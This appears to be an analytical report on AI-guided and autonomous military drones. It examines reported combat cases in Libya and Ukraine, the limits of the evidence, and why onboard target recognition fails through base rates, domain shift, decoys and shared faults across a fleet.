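A fibre-optic cable defeats radio jamming and gives the pilot a live picture until impact, so the pilot can still call off an attack, which last-mile software cannot guarantee. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones at scale, The Strategist reports, and the pilot who dismissed AI targeting expected to see more of them. War Room notes that countermeasures are already in development. Cables work well against jamming close to the front, but they do little about the shortage of pilots because each drone still needs its own. The drones can also go no farther than their cables, which makes them a poor fit for attacking convoys more than 100 kilometres away.

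In a relay network, nearby drones pass the control signal to one another. Russia put more effort into these networks after it lost access to the Starlink satellite internet service in early 2026. A large attack has plenty of drones to act as relays, but it loses some whenever the defence shoots drones down. According to CSIS, relays are not always available or reliable in battle.

One person might also supervise many drones. Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, lets three people run a mission that used to take nine, according to Dignitas Ukraine, and the company has tested it with up to 25 drones. The software plans routes and divides up the work, neither of which requires it to choose targets. If 25 drones per crew worked in battle, three crews could manage the 60 drones from the ship example. That would solve much of the numbers problem, provided the link to the drones held.

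The supervisor's attention would then limit how quickly targets could be approved. Someone who needs ten seconds to check a target needs ten minutes to check 60, and many of them may have moved by then. Recognition software can shorten the search while leaving the approval to a person. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that the ministry's video analysis detects about 70% of enemy hardware and takes about 2.2 seconds to find a target. Outsiders have not confirmed these official figures, and even if they are accurate, the software misses almost a third of the hardware.

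Cheaper defences would weaken the first step of the argument. In the illustration, a ship able to engage 60 drones instead of 20 would let through 6 of 60, not 42. If enough defenders could afford that, attackers would gain less from mass attacks and from the autonomy that makes them easier. Attackers can respond by sending more drones. Ukraine's newer interceptors also rely on AI guidance for the final approach, so cheap defence shifts some of the demand for autonomy to defenders.

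### Which kind of autonomy the argument supports

In the ship example, all 60 drones have the same target, so one person can choose the ship for the whole group before launch. The drones are therefore semi-autonomous, even if software flies the whole approach and coordinates the arrival. The same is true of drones sent to attack bombers parked on an airfield.

The standard scenario of cheap drones swarming an expensive platform is a weak case for letting software select targets. Expensive platforms are few and conspicuous, so they are the easiest targets for people to choose beforehand. The attacker does need drones that can home in on the target under jamming, and perhaps drones that can coordinate, but neither capability requires an autonomous weapon.

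A ship at sea is a partial exception because it moves. If the link fails during a long flight, the software has to find the chosen ship again, possibly among tankers and fishing boats. An army could wait until its software can reliably recognise one particular vessel, or it could let the drone attack any ship that fits the target profile. The second option is more convenient, but it would make the drone an autonomous weapon.

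Software target selection offers more when the targets are numerous, mobile and out of contact. Supply trucks behind the front fit that description, as do mobile missile launchers. Nobody can designate a truck that has not yet left its depot, and a drone that arrives without a link can either search for one or go to waste. Here the argument's last step does follow from the others, although its premises now concern ordinary trucks and not costly platforms. (Whether drones have already chosen their own targets in such attacks is a separate question of evidence.)

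Armies have their own reasons to hesitate about autonomous drones. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to stay necessary in the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres unsupervised could develop an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the BBC that the final decision should rest with a human. These positions may change after a hard year at the front, but they describe what the ministry says it wants to buy.

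Manufacturers plan to go beyond last-mile guidance. The Fourth Law described to CSIS a five-stage plan that begins with it. At a later stage, a pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map, and the drone would attack and return in radio silence. A last-mile drone already carries a camera, a computer and some recognition software, so letting it choose its target may take little more than a software update. An army that buys last-mile drones for good reasons therefore also gets most of what it needs for onboard target selection, even if it has no pressing need for it.

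### What the major powers are buying

Ukraine has the broadest range of these systems in combat. According to Tsvok, more than 200 Ukrainian companies are developing AI-enabled drones, and more than 70 AI and computer vision systems are already in use on the front line.

The United States has moved more slowly. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that the country's plan to deploy thousands of inexpensive drones had fallen short of expectations. In mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a single manager in charge of its offensive and defensive uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The order may speed up buying, but it alone does not show how much target selection the Pentagon wants to give to software.

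China has displayed AI-powered drones at a military parade, which is evidence of ambition but doesn't show how well the drones perform. The claim that one Chinese soldier can control a swarm of 200 drones remains unverified. Even if it is true, the soldier might still be choosing the targets while software flies the drones.

Russian President Vladimir Putin said that his country had made 1.5 million drones in a year and needed many more. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, says that new versions of Russia's Geran and Molniya strike drones combine relay networks with onboard target recognition, and that Russia already uses them extensively. He is well placed to examine the drones that land in Ukraine, though he is hardly neutral. It is unclear from The Strategist's account of his description whether a person approves the object that the software recognises.

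## What autonomous drones have been documented doing in combat

Public evidence that drones have chosen their own targets in combat comes mainly from one case in Libya and three in Ukraine. The evidence has improved over the years. For Libya, it is a few sentences in a UN report. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the software on captured drones, though accounts still differ on how much of the target selection the software did.

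### Libya, March 2020

In March 2020, forces supporting Libya's UN-backed government routed troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that either drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

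The claim drew a lot of attention. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quoted the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thought such an event would mark the start of a period in which AI-guided weapons fight and kill people.

The panel's wording doesn't establish that this happened, because with that "or", the sentence would be true even if no Kargu-2 had attacked anyone. The panel described what the weapons could do without a link but didn't report that any of them had done it. Crews can also fly the Kargu-2 manually (KPBS, 2021). Elsewhere the panel wrote that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but attributed them to ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons together. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that the autonomous weapons killed anybody.

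The manufacturer, STM, denied that its drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. Still, the panel's passages identify no attack in which software picked the target, so readers can't tell from them whether software or a person chose the targets.

### Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024

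The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar became public only in June 2026, about two years after it took place. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist at a press event that ten quadcopters had searched part of the front in what he called "Terminator" mode. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, according to the Ukrainian news site Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Operators saw no video and could not intervene.

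If he is right, people chose a stretch of the front and software chose everything the drones hit there. This is a much clearer claim than the UN panel's, but the physical evidence is thin. Crews flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Another Ukrainian outlet, 24 Канал, notes in *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* that nobody has published video or other proof of the attack itself. Many other weapons were also being fired at soldiers and trucks near Chasiv Yar, so something else could have hit the ones the crews found. These accounts also don't specify the target profile, so "everything it sees" could have meant people, vehicles or both.

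Kokhanovskyy is in a good position to know what the drones did. But he is also developing interceptor drones, and Ukrainian rules require a person to confirm their attacks, so he stands to gain if the government relaxes those rules. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

The test apparently was not repeated. Kokhanovskyy blames the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still more effective in war as well as more ethical. The reported result doesn't show which explanation is right. Three targets for ten drones would be a 30% success rate, about the lowest that operators told CSIS to expect from a very good FPV pilot. But ten drones are too few for a comparison, and if the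 soldiers were in the truck, a single drone may have hit all three targets.

### The V2U, from 2025

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that has been in combat since February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart that June and found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for robotics and machine vision. The agency concluded that the drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. This makes it less dependent on satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams.

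Some reports describe the V2U as selecting its own targets. Tom's Hardware refers to months of Russian "self-targeting trials" with it. The drone's parts make this plausible, since a computer that can match terrain can probably also recognise a vehicle. But the parts don't show what Russian crews used the computer for on a particular day.

The parts list in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* includes a wireless adapter of a kind common in laptops. It could have been used to load data before launch, so it doesn't prove that anyone could control the drone in flight. These accounts also don't trace any specific V2U attack from launch to impact, so they can't establish whether a person picked the target.

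People close to the war were still sceptical in April 2026, when Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, said that analysts were not really seeing drones decide to attack. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. Both statements could be true if the few uses were tests that hardly anyone outside knew about. Kokhanovskyy's story came out two months later.

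### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small fixed-wing Russian drone, flew into Zaporizhzhia in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation of 24 August. As the drone approached, its software chose what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks.

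The drone never reached them. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries. Ukraine's state news agency had at first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators gave the newspaper for believing that nobody had been flying the drone. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Russia had not encrypted their Jetson Orin computers, so the experts could open the terrain images that kept the drones on course. They also examined the code, which they said showed what kinds of object the drones had been trained to recognise and attack.

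Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. Both drones had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article. The reporters could therefore check that Russia had sent drones of this type to Zaporizhzhia, but readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials for what was inside the fatal drone.

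Those officials belong to one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. Still, their account is fairly specific, with details of a computer, a type of target and a period of testing that began in May. They also disguised propane tanks in the city, which suggests they believed their own finding.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she said this was true if the findings were correct. That caveat seems right, given who examined the drone.

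### A target or only an aim point?

Accounts of the strike largely agree on the sequence of events but not on what to call it. Hindustan Times reports that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes deaths without a human in the loop. But Tom's Hardware reports that the software chose the "final aim point", and the Greek site Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* also refers to the point of impact. Newsbeast also cites an analysis by Bondar, who finds that Russian technology of this kind is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. That doesn't contradict her comment on the strike, because a drone can select its own target even if people plan the rest of the mission.

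If the operators wanted to destroy this petrol station and the software only steered the drone towards the tanks rather than the pumps, a person had picked the target and the drone was semi-autonomous, much like a last-mile drone that aims for a particular part of a truck its operator has marked. If the operators had only chosen the station as a place to search, and the software would have attacked any propane tank it recognised there, the drone was an autonomous weapon.

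The choice between these descriptions depends on what the drone would have done if the scene had been slightly different. If it had first seen another propane tank in a yard across the road, a drone whose software confined it to the station would have flown past. The accounts of the code mention kinds of object but no such boundary, so "autonomous weapon" is the better description. It also fits the CCW chair's explanation that a weapon still falls within the experts' characterization if people set only a category of targets.

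But there is a reasonable case for calling it an aim point. Propane tanks at a petrol station usually stay in one place, and the operators may have known which ones they wanted to hit. "The tanks at this station" could then count as a specific group of targets. Even if the drone was an autonomous weapon, the operators had left it few targets to choose from, far fewer than the drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly had.

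The deaths are also weaker evidence about target selection than many headlines suggest. The drone hit a building on the way to its target, and it might have hit the same wall if an operator had marked one particular tank before launch. A pilot with a live picture might have climbed over the building or broken off the attack. The lack of a pilot and a failure of navigation therefore explain the deaths better than the software's choice of object. People also decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim", but someone who aims a missile at a fuel tank doesn't select the bystanders either.

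Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had also tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Meduza, no one has reported deaths from those attacks. Fedorov's statement is the closest thing to official confirmation that Ukraine has used such weapons, but accounts of it do not include how many drones flew or what they hit.

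It is unclear whether the ministry's ban allows these tests. Tom's Hardware describes the ban as covering attacks on people, which would allow strikes on fuel tanks, but the Ukrainian reports describe a ban on full autonomy in the final stage of any attack.

### How widely armies use AI guidance

These cases are exceptions. Hindustan Times reports that Russia and Ukraine have both flown drones with machine vision for about two years and now routinely use last-mile autonomy. According to Meduza, both sides had used machine vision at scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Major Danylo Polozhukho, who serves in a Ukrainian drone regiment that had no part in the Chasiv Yar test, told New Scientist that an operator always takes part in choosing the target in his unit too.

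Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. That month the ministry also tested drones against a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone had to lock on from at least 500 metres away and hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls.

Tenfold growth in less than nine months is good evidence that AI guidance has spread, but its scale is unclear without a starting number. An increase from 100 strikes to 1,000 would still be a small part of this drone war, while an increase from 5,000 to 50,000 would be a large one. The figure is also poor evidence of how well AI guidance works, because the ministry counted successes, not the share of attacks that succeeded. If Ukraine launched ten times as many AI-guided drones, it could have had ten times as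 many successes without any improvement in the software.

It also does not cover drones that choose their own targets. The ministry added that a human makes the decision to use the technology. This probably refers to a pilot who picks a vehicle and then switches on the guidance. But read literally, the statement would also be true of an autonomous weapon, because a person decides to launch it.

Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four Russian weapons: the V2U, the Molniya, a version of the Shahed long-range attack drone and a cruise missile. Its use in so many weapons shows how easily Russia obtains the computer, which costs a few hundred dollars and which Nvidia does not sell there, but doesn't prove that all four select their own targets. Stepanenko said in April that Russian operators still had to determine the target, after which the drone could pursue it with less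 and less help.

### Why wreckage seldom settles the question

A last-mile drone and an autonomous weapon may differ only in their software and in what a person did before the attack. An explosion may destroy the evidence of both differences, so the usual findings from wreckage may not show which kind of weapon was used.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Nobody steered the drone by radio | Whether it simply followed a set route to a target that people chose |
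| A computer suited to machine vision | The drone could process camera images | Whether it used them to navigate, to home in on a marked target or to select one |
| Stored terrain images | The drone could navigate by camera | Who chose the object at the end of the route |
| Code that lists kinds of object | The drone could recognise such objects | Whether a person approved the match or had marked one object beforehand |

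Rzeczpospolita makes the point about antennas explicitly, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* calls their absence only one indication among several. The list of objects to attack and the lack of a link are much stronger evidence together, because if a drone has both, nobody can approve a match during the flight. The case for autonomous targeting is therefore stronger for the Zaporizhzhia drone than for the V2U. It still depends on how the code handled the list, and the experts the accounts cite on the code are Ukrainian.

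Investigators could read the software only because Russia had left it unencrypted, which an army can easily change. Most of the drones they recover intact had malfunctioned, and these may not be typical of the drones that worked.

Other kinds of evidence are scarce too. A remotely piloted drone may leave a video feed or an operator's log. Small Wars Journal warns that a drone without a link may leave neither, so investigators can't check whether an attack was lawful. Such a drone could store its own images and someone might recover them, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz's view that it is impossible to verify afterwards what the drone saw is too strong as a general rule. But if the drone explodes on impact, the recording will usually be lost.

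### What nobody can count yet

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many times a type of drone attacked and how often it hit the wrong thing. The second figure is unknown even for Zaporizhzhia, the best-documented case. One of about six drones hit an apartment building. Meduza reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, some of the AI-equipped drones exploded and others failed to detonate, but the accounts don't cover what the rest of the group hit. The share that missed could be anywhere from about one in six, if the others all reached the propane tanks, to all of them, if none did.

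Developers' figures cannot fill the gap. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with more than 80% certainty, and showed images of vehicles with a percentage above each. The percentages measure the software's confidence in its own answers. They do not show how often it is right, let alone how often a drone relying on it would hit the right object under fire.

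These cases are not yet enough to establish whether autonomous weapons kill more civilians per attack than piloted drones do. The three deaths at Zaporizhzhia show that a drone of this kind can kill civilians, but not that it is more likely to do so than a piloted one. Establishing that would require comparable figures for both, from attacks on similar targets in similar places.

The total number of autonomous attacks is also unknown. Investigators look into strikes that kill civilians in cities, but probably not into a drone that hits a truck in a field or crashes without finding a target. Armies have reasons to keep their tests secret, and the Chasiv Yar story did not become public for two years. There may well have been many more autonomous attacks than are publicly known. But the known cases do not set a firm minimum, because the software may have chosen only an aim point in Zaporizhzhia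 and may have chosen nothing in Libya.

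## How onboard target recognition fails and why failures repeat across a fleet

Outsiders cannot measure how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong object in combat, but researchers can run recognition software on thousands of labelled photographs and count its mistakes. The results depend heavily on where and in what conditions the photographs were taken.

### From camera image to match

A camera image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. Recognition software passes these numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Early layers pick out edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine them into larger shapes such as wheels or a gun barrel. The software then draws boxes on the image and gives each one a label, such as "vehicle", and a score. If the label fits the target profile and the score is above a threshold that people set, the software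 reports a match.

Recognition software is trained on examples rather than given written rules for what a troop carrier looks like. People draw boxes around the vehicles in a large set of images and label them, and a training program adjusts the software's calculations until its boxes and labels match theirs. The software may therefore come to depend on things that appear alongside vehicles in those images. If most of the troop carriers stood on mud, for example, mud in a new image may make the software more likely to report a troop carrier.

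A drone's small computer also limits accuracy. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compared eight families of recognition software for a group of European research institutes and arms companies. Larger models generally did better, but the onboard computer may not run the largest ones quickly enough.

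### What a match leaves out

A match with "tank" means the object looks like the tanks in the training images. Whether attacking it is lawful depends on other facts, many of which don't change how it looks.

The law forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. If a crew climbs out of a tank with their hands up, the empty tank may still be a lawful target, but the crew are not. A profile for soldiers would have a similar problem with a man lying in a field, who may be wounded or taking cover. Vehicles can be captured, and Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so the type alone doesn't show which army is driving one. A pickup truck may belong to a farmer or a mortar team.

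Designers could add software that recognises white flags or raised hands, but it would also make errors, and people surrender in many ways. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that a weapon's software is trained on what a category of target looks like, never on the actual object it will strike. The Zaporizhzhia drone fits that description, since its code reportedly listed kinds of object. Even software that labelled everything correctly would attack some people and vehicles that the law protects.

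Published tests often leave out the harder part of the task. Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class because the civilian images used for training had no separate label for tanks. Software could get a perfect score without being able to tell a tank from a van. Liezenga and colleagues note that a human operator would still have to judge how threatening each detected vehicle was.

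### Why most matches can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, a drone searches an area with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian objects. Its software correctly matches 95% of the military vehicles to the target profile and wrongly matches 2% of the civilian objects. On average, it matches 9.5 military vehicles and 19.8 civilian objects, so only about a third of its matches are right, even though it classifies about 98% of all the objects correctly.

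The general formula is

share of matches that are right = dM / (dM + fC)

where M is the number of military objects, C the number of civilian objects, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When C is much larger than M, even a small f produces more wrong matches than right ones.

| Illustrative case | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military and 990 civilian objects, 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
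| Same software, but only 90 civilian objects | 9.5 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 990 civilian objects, stricter threshold: 80% detection, 0.2% false alarms | 8.0 | 2.0 | 80% |
| First case plus 20 decoys that match as often as real vehicles | 9.5 | 38.8 | 20% |

The first two rows use identical software. A manufacturer can't truthfully promise that a certain share of matches will be right without knowing where the army will send the drone. A stricter threshold also helps, but the drone then misses two of the ten military vehicles instead of one, and an army short of drones may not want to accept the extra misses.

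In the first case, a drone that attacks the first match it finds will hit a civilian object about two times in three. It would probably do better if it searched the whole area and then attacked the highest-scoring match, though that takes time and battery power. With a semi-autonomous drone, a person can check each match and reject the wrong ones, although people make mistakes too.

The Ukrainian defence ministry says its video analysis detects about 70% of enemy hardware, but this is only the detection rate (d). Working out how many of the matches are correct also requires the false-alarm rate (f) and the number of civilian objects.

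*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with real photographs. The team, which included researchers from a US Army laboratory, cut aerial photographs of New Zealand and Utah into small squares, few of which contained a vehicle. They captioned the squares with BLIP2, an older general-purpose captioning program, and counted any caption with the word "car" as a detection. Only 13.73% of the New Zealand squares that BLIP2 flagged contained a car. In Utah the figure was 7.18%, and BLIP2 also missed almost half of the squares that contained cars.

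BLIP2 is unlikely to be used in a weapon, and software built for the task did far better. The best balanced of the team's own detectors found 76.3% of the vehicles in the Utah test images, and 70% of its detections were right. Only 1,510 of the 270,557 images contained a vehicle, so these figures imply roughly two false detections per thousand images, about a tenth of the 2% in the illustration. The result is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the score threshold that worked best on the test images themselves. Still, it shows that recognizing rare targets isn't hopeless, although their rarity means that a false-alarm rate that sounds low may be far too high.

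### How recognition holds up in unfamiliar conditions

A detector that works well on one set of images may do much worse on another, a problem called domain shift. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on it. Changes in weather, surroundings or the appearance of objects can reduce the performance of detectors, including large models with very broad training. The problem is worse for military software because representative military images are expensive or impossible to collect.

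Most tests report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that summarises how well the software's boxes and labels match those made by people. A score of 50 doesn't mean the software found half the vehicles, or that half of its attacks would hit the right object. Scoring details also vary, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

| Test | What changed | Score without training for the change | Score with such training |
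|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Trained in New Zealand, tested in Utah | 53.1–63.2 | At least 25.7% higher, with real Utah images |
| Eker and colleagues, first set | New infrared images from a similar viewpoint | 50.8 | 67.5, with real images of the new kind |
| Eker and colleagues, second set | New infrared images from a much lower height | 25.6 | 52.3, with real images of the new kind |
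| Stein and colleagues | Camouflage on military vehicles | 56.8 | 69.9, with artificially camouflaged images |

Fang and colleagues trained four vehicle detectors on photographs of Selwyn, a district in New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah, which had more sand and rock and more off-road vehicles. Both sets of photographs had the same resolution, so the test isolates the change of place fairly well. All four detectors did much worse than when they were trained on Utah. The vehicles were civilian, but an army that trained its software on one front and then moved it to another could have the same problem.

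Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran the next two tests. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on infrared drone images, mostly taken from 80 metres or higher. It scored 63.3 on other images from the same collections, but 25.6 on the second new set, taken from only 5 to 20 metres. Training on real examples of these low-altitude images doubled the score on the same test pictures, so lack of familiarity accounts for much of the drop, although the images may also be harder.

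In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Training on artificially camouflaged images recovered a little under half of the loss. Most of the photographs show vehicles from close by and at ground level, so the test doesn't measure how well a drone would recognize vehicles from the air. The camouflaged vehicles were usually still easy to see, and the detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. That error can matter a great deal, because the types included the Russian T-90 as well as American and German tanks.

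A heat camera only partly overcomes camouflage. According to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), vehicle camouflage aims to suppress telltale features in both visible and infrared images, which makes any single sensor unreliable.

In *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), dense fog also blurred objects in images taken from high-flying drones, and software became more likely to confuse the background with a target. Training helps here too, but developers can only prepare for conditions they expect. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up the images before detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes HazyDet, a collection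 of hazy drone images with 383,000 labelled objects.

Liezenga and colleagues reported the lowest scores. They tested software on new footage from a French military site, filmed from the air, and a Norwegian one, filmed from the ground. No model scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air. These scores are a poor estimate of what an army could field, since none of the models had trained on military images. The strict scoring also took marks off if the box drawn around a tank left out its barrel, which would hardly matter in an attack. But the test does show that an army can't download free software and expect it to find distant vehicles reliably.

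Armies with years of their own drone footage could do much better than these researchers, but the amount of footage matters less than whether it covers the conditions in which the weapon will operate. Stein and colleagues needed only 360 photographs to get a high score on familiar vehicles, but the software did badly once those vehicles had camouflage. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) consider a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software trained on more than 800,000 images. That is less than ten hours of film at cinema speed, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon likely to kill people. Running time is a rough measure, though, because it doesn't show which conditions the images cover.

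### Decoys

Software can miss a camouflaged target or mistake a decoy for a real one. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes how armies have long used dummy tanks and mock airbases to mislead enemy reconnaissance. A good dummy fits the target profile because its makers copied the features the software looks for. None of the tests in the table included decoys, so their scores don't show how often software would attack one.

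Decoys fool people too, but a pilot may notice that a tank has left no tracks or hasn't moved for a week. Software that only compares appearances will miss those clues. Striking a decoy in an empty field mostly wastes a drone, but it is much more dangerous if the decoy is near houses.

Deception can also mislead the people who choose the search area. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* describes how fake footage of rocket launchers could mislead an enemy about where the launchers are. If such footage leads a commander to send autonomous weapons to an area with no launchers, M is zero and every match is wrong, however good the software is.

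### One fault in a hundred drones

A common-mode failure is one fault that makes many identical systems fail in the same way. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and each has a 2% chance of attacking the wrong object. On average, two will do so, but the risk of many wrong attacks at once depends on how likely the drones are to fail together.

If the errors are independent, the number of wrong attacks follows a binomial distribution, and ten or more drones go wrong in only about 3 of every 100,000 launches of this size. At the other extreme, all the drones may share one fault that appears in 2% of launches and affects them all.

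| For each launch of 100 drones | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 0.003% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 go wrong | Practically zero | 2% |

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two drones, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

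√[np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

If each of 100 drones has a 2% chance of error, the standard deviation of the number that err is 1.4 when the errors are independent and 14 when they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 4.6, so even a modest correlation makes large failures much more likely.

Drones in the same attack may carry the same trained model and target profile, and fly through the same fog over the same unfamiliar terrain. So an unexpected kind of camouflage or a convincing decoy that fools one drone may fool all of them.

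Shared faults are also hard to find in advance. In the example, an army that ran 50 test launches would have a 36% chance of never seeing the fault, even after flying 5,000 drones. Launching more drones on the same afternoon wouldn't help much, because they would all meet the same conditions. The army would need to test in many places and kinds of weather.

Buying software from several companies should help prevent repeated failures, but perhaps less than expected. Almost all the models that Liezenga and colleagues tested had been trained on the same public collection of everyday photographs, and all of them did badly on small objects seen from the air. All four of Fang and colleagues' detectors lost accuracy in Utah. These average scores don't show whether different models missed the same vehicles, but they suggest that different designs can share a weakness, either because they learned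 from similar images or because the task is hard for all of them.

Errors can also repeat when people select the targets. A false intelligence report could send 100 pilots to attack the same wrong building, and semi-autonomous drones may all have the same fault in their tracking software. But when a different person looks at each target, one of them may notice that the supposed troop carriers are school buses and warn the others. If 100 drones select their own targets and have no communications link, nobody can stop the rest after the first one makes a mistake.

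### Could software make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Soldiers make terrible mistakes, and some commit crimes. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whose book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* appeared in 2009, is the best-known advocate of the view that machines could do better. On this view, even imperfect machines would be worth using if they harmed fewer civilians than the soldiers they replaced, because refusing to use them would lead to more deaths.

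Supporters of onboard target selection argue that a drone can be more cautious than a soldier. A soldier who waits to be certain whether an approaching person is a civilian may be killed if the person is an enemy. A drone has no life to protect, so an army can program it to hold fire whenever the match is doubtful and accept the loss of some drones. Software also doesn't get tired or angry, so it applies the same threshold to its hundredth target as to its first, even in a village where the enemy killed a soldier the day before. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command made this case in 2005, and *Warfare* (2026) quotes him: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

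*Warfare*, a short reference article on autonomous weapons, adds that machines might be more transparent than people. It cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Software would not hide a killing to protect a comrade, and investigators could examine any of its records that survived the attack.

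Common-mode faults repeat across a fleet because the drones run identical software, but an update can also correct them across the fleet. This can be done faster than an army could retrain all its soldiers. Engineers can also test a recognition program on a million images before anyone uses it in war, which is much more testing than any recruit gets.

This is a serious argument, but parts of it apply less to drones than to robots that replace infantry. A drone pilot is usually some distance from the target and doesn't have to shoot first to survive. A semi-autonomous drone is just as expendable as an autonomous weapon, so its operator can also hold fire when in doubt. Much of the benefit of removing fear comes from taking the soldier out of danger, and an army can get that benefit without letting software pick the target. The points about fatigue and anger are stronger, because drone pilots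 also get tired and angry.

Reliable obedience is also not always an advantage, because software will apply whatever target profile its users load, while a soldier may refuse an order to fire on civilians. An army may also set a looser threshold than it could because it wants more hits. The figures on unreported crimes are troubling, but they concern cover-ups, not how often soldiers attack the wrong person by mistake.

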